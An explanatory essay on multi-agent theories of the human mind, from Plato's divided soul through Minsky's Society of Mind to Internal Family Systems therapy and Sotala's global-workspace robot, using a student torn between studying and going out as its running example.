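# Multi-agent theories of mind: can the human mind be modelled as competing parts with values of their own?

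## What it means to say that a mind has parts with values of their own

Multi-agent theories of mind describe the human mind as a collection of parts that want different things and compete to control one body. Philosophers have proposed versions since antiquity, and psychotherapists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have added their own. All of them try to explain inner conflict, which most people know well.

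A student has an exam on Friday, and on Wednesday evening her friends text her that they are going out at nine. She wants to study tonight, but she also wants to go out. She reads the same paragraph of her notes three times, puts her phone in a drawer, and takes it out again a few minutes later.

One can describe someone with two wishes as a single person who has both, or as containing two parts that each have one. Much of the dispute over multi-agent theories is about whether the second description adds anything true to the first.

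### Plato's argument from conflict

In Book IV of the *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Plato argues that at least some inner conflicts show that the soul has parts. Socrates, the main speaker, says that a single thing cannot act or be affected in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time, unless a different part of it is involved in each. An archer seems to push the bow away and draw it closer at once, but one hand pushes and the other draws. Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, yet thirsty people sometimes want a drink and refuse it at the same moment. Socrates concludes that the wanting and the refusing must belong to different parts of the soul. He calls the part that forbids drinking *reason*, because the refusal comes from calculation, and the part that urges it *appetite*. He then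 adds *spirit*, the part with which people get angry, citing a story about Leontius, who longed to look at some corpses at a place of execution, felt disgust at the longing, and finally ran up to them cursing his own eyes.

The student, as described so far, does not fit. Opposed attitudes need no division of the soul if they concern different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* gives the example of someone who wants champagne and also wants a martini, and the student's desires to study and to go out seem very similar. *Plato’s Republic*, a modern guide to the dialogue of the same name, likewise holds that when a person is both very hungry and very tired, the stronger desire will probably win, and that this shows many desires rather than a divided soul.

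Plato's conclusion follows only if the student wants to go out and at the same time opposes going out, because she has calculated that two evenings are barely enough for her remaining reading. In *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato’s Republic*, Rachel Singpurwalla, whose own example is a person torn between finishing a project and watching a movie, takes Socrates to be interested in conflicts between an impulse and a reasoned judgement of that same impulse. Many real evenings like the student's include such a judgement, so it seems fair to grant Plato the example.

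Plato's argument depends on the factual premise that the conflicting pulls happen at the same time, which is harder to grant. The Stoics held that an adult's mind is a single thing without parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* quotes their reply from Plutarch, that the one mind turns in both directions, too fast for us to notice. The student's hand going to the drawer and back looks rather like that, and introspection is poor at telling rapid switching from a simultaneous pull, so Plato had no means of checking his premise.

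Even if the premise is granted, the principle can only show where some division must exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not characterise what lies on either side. It also does not settle how many parts there are, since appetite includes so many desires that it might need dividing too. To fill these gaps, Plato relies on broad patterns of character. Some people organise their lives around wisdom, some around honour and some around money, and he explains the difference by which part rules. Commentators still disagree about what kind of thing a part is. Singpurwalla considers three accounts, all compatible with the example of the thirsty man: lasting drives, small agents with their own aims and reasoning, and (her own suggestion) distinct sources of judgement, one working from reasoning and the others from how things appear.

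In 1982 Donald Davidson made a related argument, that we have to postulate a divided mind to make sense of irrationality. Suppose the student leaves at nine while still believing that she ought to stay in. Christopher Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato’s Republic*, calls this strict akrasia (Greek for weakness of will). He separates it from the case in which desire first changes her judgement, so that at nine she sincerely thinks a night off will do her good and at breakfast she thinks otherwise. The second case is compatible with a single mind that changes its view. Strict akrasia is harder to reconcile with a single mind, though perhaps not impossible. The philosopher John Heil objected that Davidson's divided mind is implausible once the metaphor is spelled out, and that other models explain irrationality without division. Miguel Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, defends Davidson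 against both objections.

### Parts, values and learning

A *part* is any subsystem of a mind that a theory treats as having its own aim, whether or not it really has one. Some writers call it a "subagent". A *value* is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes over others when choosing. The student's attachment to her friends, which shapes her weekends and her choice of flat, is a value, while the itch to look at her phone when it buzzes is a momentary urge. *Valuation* is the process that assigns worth to options so that a person can choose one.

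Many modern theories trace values to *reinforcement learning*, in which actions that led to reward become more likely to be repeated. In the simplest version, the learner estimates how good something will be, then adjusts the estimate by a fraction of the difference between the outcome and the estimate. If the student's brain expects an evening out to be worth 5, the evening turns out to be worth 8, and the fraction is one tenth, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 5.3. A dull evening would lower it again. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's temporal-difference model, the learner corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. The error is r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward at this step, V is the predicted worth of a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over many evenings, the predicted worth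 spreads back from the bar to the walk there and then to the message on her phone, which would explain why the buzz of her phone can be enough to make her want to go out.

A learner like this has one reward and one valuation, so reinforcement learning does not by itself imply parts. A *modular agent* does have parts, because it is a learning system in which several learners, each with its own reward, share one body. In the student, one learner might be rewarded for progress with her work and another for spending time with other people.

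Whether to call such a learner an "agent" is partly a matter of taste, because the word covers a very wide range of things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, applies it near the simple end of that range, to neurons. He suggests that brain cells, though no more conscious than yeast, are competent agents that compete for energy and raw materials and gain them by becoming influential in their networks. The essay reports a change of opinion and describes no experiment. Marvin Minsky's agents are also individually mindless.

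Plato's appetite is a good deal more capable, though scholars dispute how capable. Hendrik Lorenz denies that it can reason about means and ends, and suggests that it loves money because children hear stories that praise money. Bobonich answers that children also hear stories that praise justice, yet far fewer of them come to take an appetitive pleasure in it. He also points to ex-smokers, who can devise elaborate ways to get cigarettes while judging throughout that it would be better not to smoke. The same question arises for the student. The part of her that favours going out may respond only to the buzz, or it may be able to work out that if she skips the last chapter she can still catch the nine o'clock bus.

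### Three claims that are easy to run together

The *descriptive claim* is that talk of parts is a useful way to describe and predict a person. A friend who thinks of the student as having one part that cares only about company and another that cares only about her degree might predict that she will study if she is in the library by six, and go out if she is at home when the message arrives. This claim implies nothing about her brain. Kaj Sotala defends at least this much in *Sequence introduction*, the opening post of a series on the website LessWrong. He calls the usual model of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to matter. He gives akrasia as one case where the model fails, and describes it as disagreement among subagents. The descriptive claim would be weaker if a single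 ranking of her options, together with a few facts about her situation, predicted her evenings just as well, or if the friend had to invent a new part every time a prediction failed.

The *mechanism claim* is that the brain actually computes several separate valuations that compete. If so, one process in the student ranks studying above going out, another ranks going out above studying, and something settles the contest. This is a much stronger claim than that several considerations matter to her. Suppose that studying gets 8 points and going out 2 on account of the exam, while studying gets 1 and going out 6 on account of the company. Added together, the scores favour studying by 9 to 8. A brain could make that choice by computing two valuations and adding them, or by computing one valuation that takes both the exam and the company as inputs, so we cannot tell from her behaviour tonight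 which it did.

Evidence for the mechanism claim has to come from inside the brain. Recordings that showed two complete and contrary rankings of the options at the same time, each able to drive action without the other, would support the claim. Damage that removed one ranking and spared the other would also help, although damage to something that only feeds into a ranking could look much the same. Finding only one value for each option at every stage where options compete would count heavily against the claim.

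The *agency claim* is that the parts themselves act to get their way or to stay in existence. In the student's case, the part that favours going out would do more than influence her decision at nine o'clock. It would make the notes seem duller, supply the thought that tired people learn nothing anyway, and perhaps have led her on Monday to promise to see these friends on Wednesday. The claim would gain support if the part found another way to get what it wanted whenever one was blocked. For example, she might switch her phone off and soon afterwards remember a book that she must return to one of the friends that night. The claim would lose support if blocking one route never led to another, or if habit explained each of these episodes separately. Even flexible behaviour has another possible explanation, which is that the student as a whole person is good at planning and might use that ability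 to serve a desire that cannot plan. The same explanation could apply to the ex-smoker's scheme for getting cigarettes.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't always mean accepting the others. A therapist can talk about parts with a client and hold no opinion about the brain. The mechanism claim could be true but useless for describing anyone if there were millions of competing valuations. The agency claim needs the most evidence, because a part that acts has to exist somewhere, so anyone who makes the claim first needs evidence for something close to the mechanism claim.

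### The homunculus problem

The *homunculus problem* (*homunculus* is Latin for "little man") is the objection that explaining a mind by smaller minds inside it leaves mind unexplained. If the student wants to go out because a little person inside her wants to go out, the little person's wanting still needs an explanation. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* compares the result to a set of Russian dolls, since the controller inside needs a controller of its own.

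The regress is a particular problem for theories that use parts to explain inner conflict, because a part with its own aim, calculations and desires could be conflicted too. Singpurwalla reports this as an objection to readings of Plato that treat the parts as agent-like. The student's company-loving part, for example, might be torn between the bar and a party across town, and it would then need parts of its own.

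She also reports a worry about unity. If the student is three agents, it is unclear what makes her one person and which of them is her. Eric Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, says that Plato treats the soul as both many and one. We likewise hold the whole student responsible for Friday's exam, even if only her appetite led her to the bar. Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, thinks the answer depends on what a self is. If a self is a persona that emerges from mental processes, a person may well have several in conflict, but if it is the substrate that makes those processes possible, the conflict takes place within one self.

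The standard answer to the regress is that homunculi are harmless if those at each level are less intelligent than those above. Dennett gave the classic version in 1978. He divides a clever system into less clever subsystems, then keeps dividing until each remaining piece need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, spells out the conditions for this answer. The parts' capacities must be different from the capacity they explain and simpler than it, and the same must hold at every further step until nothing left requires intelligence. Whatever in the student favours going out might then consist of a detector for messages from friends, a stored number for how well such evenings have gone, and a comparator, none of which wants company.

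Figdor thinks the conditions are unnecessary. A planet and the nuclei of its atoms both rotate, and nobody calls that explanation empty. She argues that we need some familiarity with a capacity and an objective standard, usually a set of equations, for when something has it. Sutton and Barto intended their model for neural assemblies as well as whole animals, and a later simulation by Suri and Schultz applied it to actual patterns of neural activity. On her view, a group of neurons can therefore predict reward in the same sense as the student does.

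That seems right for a single capacity described by an equation. It gives less support to the idea of a part with beliefs, plans and a will to survive, because repeating one capacity inside a mind is very different from repeating the whole mind. Figdor allows that one perhaps cannot build a dog out of tiny dogs. A reinforcement learner with one stored number easily passes the standard test. An appetite that plans its route to the bus stop comes much closer to failing it, and the more a theory relies on such planning, the more fully it must explain how the planning works.

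### Where the theories differ

Minsky describes a mind as made of agents that are each too simple to have a mind themselves. Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, works with parts that have beliefs and goals. Other theorists describe short-range and long-range interests that bargain over a person's choices, or learned circuits that keep themselves in use. An opposing view is that everything the student cares about feeds into one valuation, and that her "parts" are only its inputs. Supporters of these views disagree about what brain data show, whether a well-designed brain would contain conflicting parts, whether competing parts can settle on shared values, and what kind of future a person with such parts would want.

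## Minsky's society of mind

In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, computer scientists at MIT, spent several years with their students getting a computer with a mechanical hand and a television camera to stack children's blocks. They needed hundreds of small programs, and no single method of seeing the blocks worked well alone. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces Minsky's theory to this experience. Minsky and Papert drafted a book about it in the 1970s but gave up because they thought the ideas were not mature enough. Minsky continued by himself, and *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986) argues that a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless.

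### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge had already modelled perception as competing processes in *Pandemonium: A Paradigm for Learning* (1959), which described a pattern-recognising machine as layers of "demons". In a machine that reads printed letters, for example, some demons each measure one feature, such as a crossbar or slanting sides. Each demon in the next layer stands for one letter, adds up the weighted feature reports, and "shrieks" in proportion to the total. If the A-demon gives a crossbar a weight of 3 and slanting sides a weight of 4, and the H-demon gives them 3 and −2, a figure with both features scores 7 for A and 1 for H. A decision demon then picks the loudest. Learning adjusts the weights, and Selfridge also proposed replacing feature demons that contributed little with altered versions of useful ones.

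These demons compete to identify what is in front of the machine, and none of them has a stake in what happens next. Minsky applied competition to choosing what to do. He also doubted that every mind needs an equivalent of the decision demon, because some inner conflicts never reach a final decision and keep troubling us.

### Agents and agencies

Minsky defines an *agent* in the book's *Glossary and Bibliography* as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. An *agency* is a group of parts considered in terms of what the group can do. His main example is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower; Add, which puts on another block; and End, which decides when the tower is high enough. Add turns on Find, Get and Put. Get needs Move and Grasp, and so on down to the agents that work the muscles.

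Builder seems to know how to build towers when seen from the outside, but it consists only of switches that turn each other on and off. Minsky compares it to a steering wheel, which a driver treats as the thing that turns the car and a mechanic treats as one part in a chain of shafts and gears. He avoids the homunculus problem by replacing any agent whose job turns out to need intelligence with a society of simpler agents.

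Agents often don't form a simple hierarchy like Builder's. See and Move, for example, can each work for the other. See may need Move to shift the front block so it can tell whether a scene contains two blocks or three, while Move needs See to keep the arm from hitting anything. The word "society" can mislead. Singh points out that people can do many kinds of work, whereas Minsky's agents are highly specialised.

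### How a conflict ends

Most children also like knocking towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. If Wrecker becomes active when there is nothing to smash, it can put Builder to work first. The two conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but still too short for Builder. Wrecker could prevail, since it activated Builder, but Minsky thinks a real child's mind is more complicated. He supposes that a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, activated both. Play-with-Blocks is also holding off Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals, while Play, the agent above all three, is holding off Eat and Sleep.

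Minsky's *principle of non-compromise* is that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. While Builder and Wrecker fight over the tower, Play-with-Blocks weakens against the agents for playing with dolls and animals. If the conflict continues, Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep takes over, which ends the dispute because the child stops playing.

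Minsky gives no equations for this, but made-up numbers show how it could work. Suppose Play starts with a strength of 10 and Sleep with 7, and tiredness adds 0.1 to Sleep every minute. If the game goes smoothly, Sleep catches up after 30 minutes. If a conflict between Builder and Wrecker also weakens Play by 0.5 a minute, the gap closes by 0.6 a minute and the game ends after 5 minutes.

Minsky says that small agents cannot compromise because they know too little to negotiate. He allows that the larger agencies in an actual child might learn to. Wrecker, for example, might wait for one more block because a taller tower makes a louder crash. An agency can also keep working after it loses control. When Sleep has sent a child to bed, she may go on building towers in her head. A child called away from a game may kick the tower over, because Play no longer restrains Wrecker, and Wrecker needs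 only one kick.

Suppose the student with an exam on Friday can't decide whether to reread her notes or try an old exam paper. The principle predicts that the longer she dithers, the more easily her friends' message about nine o'clock will draw her away, even though neither option has anything to do with them. Minsky appeals to the common experience that we ignore small distractions when work is going well and give in to them when it isn't. That seems true, but a mind with a single valuation would behave in much the same way, because studying would come to seem less worthwhile after an hour of dithering that achieved little. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to compare students who are making equal progress, only some of whom are torn over how to go on.

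Minsky also gave the principle a second form in the glossary, where he says that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and hand control to an independent one. *Papert's Principle*, an extract from a later chapter, applies this to comparing quantities. Water in a tall, thin glass looks like more because it is taller and like less because it is thinner. When the agents for height and thinness are both active, an administrator above them stays silent and leaves the answer to other agencies. Singh similarly describes a mental manager that brings in a third agent with a different perspective. The child with the glass still gets an answer, unlike the child who leaves the tower for lunch and drops the question.

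### Work, Anger and Sleep

Minsky takes another example from his own experience. He was trying to concentrate on a problem and getting sleepy when he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. An angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working for a while, even though this sort of problem had never interested Challenger.

In Minsky's analysis, an agency called Work needed to stop Sleep but could not do so directly, so it used a fantasy about Challenger to arouse Anger, which held Sleep off. He calls this *exploitation*, meaning that one agency uses another without understanding how it works. In *16.1 Emotion*, a later section of the book, he compares Work's use of Anger to using a stick to reach something.

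Minsky gives an evolutionary explanation for the detour. If Work could turn Sleep off, we would wear our bodies out, and if it could turn Anger on, we would be fighting all the time. A species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. He concludes that evolution removed the direct connections and that fantasies provide indirect ones. This would also explain why so few tricks of self-control work well, since a perfect one would be dangerous. Minsky (2007) set his MIT students an exercise on the subject. In its worked example, someone who is tired and wants to study for a test might remember failing one, to arouse fear, or imagine competing with a colleague, to arouse anger.

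The evolutionary argument is plausible, but the story does not show that Work came up with the fantasy. As with the ex-smoker's schemes, the whole person may have done the planning. Minsky himself qualifies the story a few pages later, saying that his desire to work and his annoyance with Challenger were probably mixed together from the start, so it is inappropriate to ask which came first. Solving the problem would have hurt Challenger, so Anger could equally have been using Work.

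### Memory, censors and the B-brain

A mind built like this needs some way to bring back a combination of agents that worked before. Minsky proposed the *K-line*, an agent whose only function is to turn on a particular set of other agents. When someone solves a problem, a K-line attaches to the agents active at the time. Activating it later puts the person back into something like the same state of mind, which Singh notes includes what they learned from false starts.

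In the course slides *The Society of Mind*, Muco (2015) illustrates the idea with a bicycle repair, in which you paint every tool you use red so that you can find it next time. Muco marks this as a bad policy, presumably because all the tools would soon be red. In Minsky's theory, a K-line attaches firmly to agents at a certain level of detail and more weakly to those above and below. A K-line from the student's last exam might therefore bring back how she planned her revision, but only faintly recall the chapters she read.

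Minsky thinks that much of what people learn is what to avoid. A *suppressor* blocks an action after the bad idea has come up. A *censor* works earlier, on the states of mind that usually lead to the idea, so that the idea never comes up. A suppressor might stop the student as she reaches for the drawer with her phone in it, while a censor would turn her thoughts elsewhere before she remembered the phone. Minsky links censors to Freud's work on jokes, and suspects that agents of this kind make up most of human memory. He says in the glossary that experimental psychologists have neglected them, presumably because it is hard to study what people do not think. This explanation is fair, but the same difficulty makes his suspicion about memory hard to check.

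A *B-brain* is any part of the brain connected only to another part, the *A-brain*, and not to the outside world. It can supervise the A-brain without understanding what the A-brain is working on, by detecting signs of trouble such as repetition or needless detail. When the student reads the same paragraph for the third time, a B-brain could detect the repetition without any information about her subject. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Minsky said that any single way of working gets stuck on some problems, so the parts of a mind must either know when they are doing badly or have critics.

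### Where lasting values come from

Minsky thinks infants are born with *proto-specialists*, agencies that deal with needs such as food, warmth and defence. Eat and Sleep are presumably among them. He traces lasting values instead to the people a child is attached to.

Minsky's theory of *attachment learning* is that the presence of someone a child is attached to changes what she learns. Ordinary success and failure improve her ways of reaching goals she already has, but a parent's praise or blame can change the goals themselves. In Singh's summary, a child who is praised by her parent for solving a problem looks for more problems like it, but avoids them if her parent disapproves. A student may care about doing well for its own sake because her spelling tests once delighted her mother.

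Attachment learning is one of Minsky's more testable ideas because it predicts that the same praise will change what a child later chooses to do if it comes from a parent, but only how well she does it if it comes from a stranger. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, by contrast, it makes no difference who provides a reward of a given size.

Minsky calls the lasting standards that people acquire *ideals*, whether they are ethical or everyday. He thinks a mind needs stable ideals because long plans inevitably conflict with other interests. In one of his examples, someone who wants a large, expensive house realises that it would mean saving for years and perhaps becoming thriftier. Starting such a plan is easy, but something has to stop the person from abandoning it a month later. Minsky suspects that people manage this by tying their largest plans to their slowest-changing agencies,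 the ones that hold their ideals. Without lasting ideals, he says, we could not trust ourselves to carry out our plans, and other people could not trust us either.

On Minsky's account, children absorb their values and ideals from parents, peers and even mythical heroes and villains, not through negotiation among Eat, Sleep and Play. The agencies that form early in life influence later ones. When a passing inclination clashes with an ideal, the person feels guilt or discomfort and can reduce it by changing either what she does or how she feels. Minsky says that agencies formed in early childhood must determine whether she changes her behaviour or her feelings, but he does not explain how.

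### What changed in *The Emotion Machine*

In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky largely replaced the word "agent" with "resource". He explained that too many readers had imagined agents as personlike things that could cooperate as people do. In Section 3.8, "Emotional Exploitation", he retells the Challenger story with Work as a resource. In this version, Challenger is a close friend from a different field with whom Minsky had recently argued.

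The treatment of emotion changed more. In 1986 Anger was one agency among many. In the later theory, as Muco summarises it, each major emotional state is a way of thinking that results from turning some resources on and others off. Singh, writing before the book came out, says that K-lines now select the resources. This makes anger look less like a part that wants to fight and more like a change in how the whole mind works. Minsky's draft *Chapter III. From Pain to Suffering* treats severe pain similarly. A mild or brief pain may not bother someone much, but a growing one can set off a cascade that overcomes the rest of the mind.

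Minsky also expanded the B-brain into a series of levels. Muco's slides use the example of Joan, who hears a car as she crosses the street and decides to sprint. Turning towards the sound is instinctive, recognising it as a car is learned, and deciding to run takes deliberation. At higher levels she can think about how she decided, whether she decided well, and whether she lived up to her principles. In Singh's version, the top level contains her self-ideals. This gives values a definite place in the mind, but it doesn't explain how an ideal at the top overrules an urge near the bottom.

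### Reviews, replies and programs

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of *The Society of Mind* in 1991, including ones by Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg and George Reeke. The book has obvious gaps as science. Minsky offers no experiments of his own on people and almost no predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, and he says at the start that there is nothing very technical in it. The blogger dyb, in *minsky society of mind at 40*, blames the computers of the time and describes Minsky's book as the one you write "when you can theorize but cannot run".

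The mechanisms are loosely specified too. In the glossary, Minsky says he assumed that every agent is either completely active or completely quiet, but the principle of non-compromise requires agents that gradually weaken. One could resolve this inconsistency by treating an agency's strength as the number of its active agents, but other solutions are possible and would make different predictions about how long the child's game lasts.

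In *Society of Mind*, Minsky (1991) answered the four reviews published in the same issue. Singh draws on two points from the reply. Minsky explained that he had reused the words "agent" and "agency" because English has no standard way to distinguish what a piece of machinery does, as seen from outside, from how it works inside. He also proposed that agencies could exchange complicated ideas by having the sender signal the steps for constructing an idea and the receiver carry out matching steps in its own terms. The first point clears up some confusion and the second adds detail, but neither provides a test against human behaviour.

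In a 1977 paper that Singh quotes, Minsky anticipated complaints about missing detail. He answered that detail misses the point if nobody can use it to make a machine think. By that standard, the theory had made little progress by 2003. Singh found few attempts to implement much of the book, and his finding carries some weight because he admired the book and was collaborating with Minsky. Pattie Maes had built a planning system directly inspired by the book. Nobody had produced a literal implementation of K-lines, but Robert Hearn had designed a programming language with K-lines as a basic element, and Jaime Carbonell had used the idea in a method that reapplies the whole search behind an old solution, including its failed branches. Singh also considers Cyc, a database of over a million commonsense facts and rules, but thinks it contained too little knowledge about thinking itself to qualify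 as an implementation.

Singh's explanation is that Minsky was ahead of his time. dyb is harsher about the specific mechanisms, listing K-lines among the things that did not survive, but thinks the emphasis on varied parts and conflict between them held up. Even a complete working program would not settle whether human minds work the same way. The MIT robot showed that hundreds of small procedures can stack blocks, but it did not show that children stack them like that.

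### How much Minsky claims

Minsky accepts the descriptive claim, but he thinks the single-self picture is also useful because we have one body, which can only be in one place, and because we need to hold individuals responsible for what they do. He objects that the single self explains nothing about how a mind works.

Minsky clearly intends his account literally. In the glossary he says that a person's agencies may each have different goals without the person being aware of them, and in the unpublished 1976 draft that Singh quotes, he and Papert wrote that the participants in our inner conversations really exist. This is most of the mechanism claim, but it leaves out valuation. Builder adds blocks until End stops it or a stronger agency takes over, without ranking a taller tower against a smashed one. Recordings of two complete and contrary rankings in the brain would therefore support the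 mechanism claim but lend little support to Minsky's version of it. Evidence of processes that shut each other down without any ranking would support his version better.

How well the agency claim fits a part depends on the part's size. Minsky says that small agents are too limited to negotiate or to understand one another. Larger agencies come closer to fitting it, since Work finds a way round when it cannot stop Sleep directly, and an agency that has lost control can keep working and be ready for its next chance. But the theory does not require Work or Wrecker to act for its own survival, and the Challenger story can be explained just as easily by saying that a tired man knew how to keep himself awake.

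## Parts with beliefs and goals: Internal Family Systems, the workspace model and predictive processing

Minsky's agents are too simple to have beliefs, but the parts in Internal Family Systems (IFS), the therapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, have beliefs, memories and fears. Some clients know their parts by name. Schwartz told Kal Kseib, in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'* (2021), that the mind is naturally multiple. He believes that people are born with their parts and that every part starts out with something useful to offer, but that trauma and damaged early relationships force some of them into harmful roles.

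### Exiles, managers and firefighters

IFS has three of these roles. An *exile* holds the memory of an event that the person could not cope with at the time, and it floods the mind with pain when it surfaces. A *manager* tries to arrange the person's life so that the exile never surfaces. A *firefighter* numbs the pain or distracts the person from it once the exile has surfaced. Kaj Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) gives the example of someone whose exile holds memories of romantic rejections. A manager keeps this person from asking anyone out, and if they do ask and get turned down, a firefighter gets them to drink that evening.

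The original event can be an ordinary childhood upset, if the child felt unable to handle it. Suppose a teacher once read the student's terrible mark out to the class. A manager might now keep her rereading notes she already knows, because an old exam paper could go badly. If she tries the paper anyway and gets stuck on the first question, a firefighter might make the bar seem irresistible. The part that favours going out would then want distraction rather than company, and anything absorbing would do. Minsky's explanation is instead that dithering weakens the agency for studying. One could test the IFS explanation by seeing whether she reaches for her phone mostly after a question goes badly.

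Schwartz adds a *Self* that is separate from the parts. It has eight qualities beginning with C, including calmness, curiosity and compassion. IFS therapists hold that everyone has a Self, however traumatised they are.

A session starts with the client looking inwards for a part. *What Is Going On In IFS?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a client searching for whatever is sabotaging her relationships. She finds a snake called Sabby, who says she has been protecting the client from heartbreak since the client's last breakup. The client is supposed to discover Sabby rather than invent her, and if she offers Sabby a bargain, she has to find out whether Sabby accepts.

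Next the client checks whether she is seeing things from the part's point of view, which IFS calls *blending*. To separate from it, she might picture the part some distance away, draw it, or pick an object at home to stand for it. She does the same with any other part that intrudes, such as one that is annoyed with Sabby, until only the Self seems to be left. Then she asks the protective part what it is afraid of and tries to persuade it to let her reach the exile. She shows the exile that the old situation is over and that she could handle something like it today. If this works, the exile stops hurting and the protectors can take up better roles.

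Taken literally, this is a very strong form of the agency claim. Sabby has a purpose and a strategy, and she can turn down an offer. This brings back the homunculus problem, because a snake that can negotiate already has most of the abilities that a theory of mind should explain.

### What the therapy's results can show

When Sotala looked for peer-reviewed evidence for Internal Family Systems (IFS) in 2019, he found only a few isolated papers with titles like "pilot study". *Internal family systems therapy* (2022), an article in the Australian Psychological Society's magazine InPsych, called IFS "evidence-based" and described a growing body of research.

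The early trials were small. In a trial published in 2013, Nancy Shadick and colleagues randomly assigned 39 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of IFS and 40 to a minimal education programme. The IFS group finished with less pain and better physical function. A year later they still reported less joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression, but the researchers found no lasting benefit for anxiety or the disease itself. In 2017 Shelley Haddock and colleagues compared IFS with established treatments in a few dozen female college students with depression, and both groups improved by about the same amount. In 2021 Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues treated 17 adults who had post-traumatic stress disorder after several kinds of childhood trauma. A month after treatment, about nine in ten of those assessed no longer met the criteria for the disorder, but the study had no comparison group.

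These results are encouraging but inconclusive. The arthritis patients in the education group had far less contact with a therapist, which could account for some of the difference. The study of students was too small to show that the treatments work equally well. *Book Review*, another Astral Codex Ten post, argues that there is always some fashionable new therapy that does very well in its first few small studies.

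Studies of this size also provide little evidence about harm. If none of 39 people gets worse because of a treatment, the true rate of harm could still be about 7%. One risk of the method itself is that a client who keeps looking until she finds a part, and treats whatever appears as a discovery, could mistake an image suggested by the therapist's question for something that happened to her. This matters most with exiles, because they are supposed to hold real memories.

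Even a large trial with excellent results would not show that parts exist. Someone in IFS spends hours with a sympathetic listener, faces memories she usually avoids and practises being kind to herself. Any of these might help a person whose brain has a single valuation. A healer who believed in demons could bring real relief in much the same way, but that would not be evidence that demons exist. A more informative trial would give two groups the same hours, the same memories and the same encouragement, and have only one group address a part. If that group did better, the result would still be ambiguous, because people may find it easier to feel compassion for a frightened child than for a habit of avoiding exams.

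Sotala argues in his post that something like IFS could be true, without resting his case on cure rates. He says a set of observations changed his mind. He thought IFS was nonsense the first two times he read about it. Later, while using a different technique for settling internal disagreements, he kept noticing odd things that he afterwards found IFS predicted. Schwartz likewise says he found parts through decades of research and clinical work.

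This is better evidence than a cure rate, though people who look for parts may be inclined to find them. Clients also hear answers they did not expect, which is some evidence for parts, but surprise does not require a second agent. Sotala mentions that some novelists experience their characters as real people who talk to them and even bother them at the supermarket, and few people would conclude that the characters have values of their own. He also reports that his own parts feel more like bodily sensations and fragments of desire than like people, and that IFS works very well for him anyway. He suspects that some brains use the machinery for modelling other people to represent their own inner workings. On that view, Sabby's face and voice belong to the client's representation of a part, and the part itself could be much simpler. Steven Byrnes's rival account, which belongs with the case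 for a single valuation, explains felt parts without separate valuations.

### A robot that is afraid of stoves

Sotala designs an imaginary robot to show what a simpler part might be. Its central component comes from global workspace theory, an influential theory of consciousness in neuroscience. A *global workspace* is a proposed brain-wide channel that broadcasts one piece of information at a time to many specialised processes, and its content is roughly what the person is conscious of. If there is a bang outside while you are reading, a process that was already monitoring sounds pushes the bang into the workspace, and you lose your place on the page.

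The robot develops its parts in stages.

1. It pokes a hot stove. Its damage sensors pass a threshold, so it drops everything else and gets away. It also stores a memory of the situation and of what led up to it.
2. It replays the memory in its workspace and uses it to train a *fear model*, which learns to recognise similar situations. When the robot sees a stove in another kitchen, or only imagines cooking, the fear model puts fear into the workspace. This corresponds to an exile.
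3. A second program learns which actions tend to end with the fear model going off, and blocks them in advance. It might keep the robot out of kitchens altogether. This is a manager.
4. A third program learns what makes the fear stop once it has started. This is a firefighter.

Sotala adapted the fear model and the manager from published machine-learning research, so neither requires a little person. He also reverses IFS's explanation of exiles. In IFS, the mind splits off an exile to protect itself from damage. Sotala thought this made no evolutionary sense, because a frightening event is only information to the brain. In the robot, the memory is isolated so that the robot never forgets the danger.

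The programs compete for the workspace by voting. At each step the robot randomly picks one of the contents they submitted, with a probability proportional to its votes. An intention leads to action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

A made-up example (Sotala gives no figures) shows how much power this gives a minority. Suppose the intention to cook has 6 votes, fear has 2, and an action needs three steps in a row. The intention wins each step with probability 6/8, and all three with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. If a manager then adds 4 votes for looking at pictures, the intention still has the most votes, but its chance of winning each step falls to 6/12 and its chance of winning all three to about 13%. The robot will probably cook eventually, but only after a long time doing other things, much like a person who procrastinates. The odds are worse in Sotala's version,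 because the program that makes sensible plans has only a few votes of its own.

Each program has access only to what reaches the workspace, not to the other programs, but they can still form alliances without negotiating. If curiosity keeps proposing to poke the stove again, a manager can learn that voting for "cook dinner" keeps that proposal out. The robot may never find out that it has a manager, because it notices only that it keeps forgetting to do something or finds a good idea oddly boring. Another program, which narrates the robot's actions as if a single agent had chosen them, then reports that Robby is sometimes forgetful.

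Managers and firefighters in this design respond to the fear rather than the danger, and the two can differ. A manager may block even thinking about stoves, which makes it harder for the robot to learn which stoves are safe. Similarly, if the student avoids the old exam paper, she feels less afraid but becomes more likely to fail.

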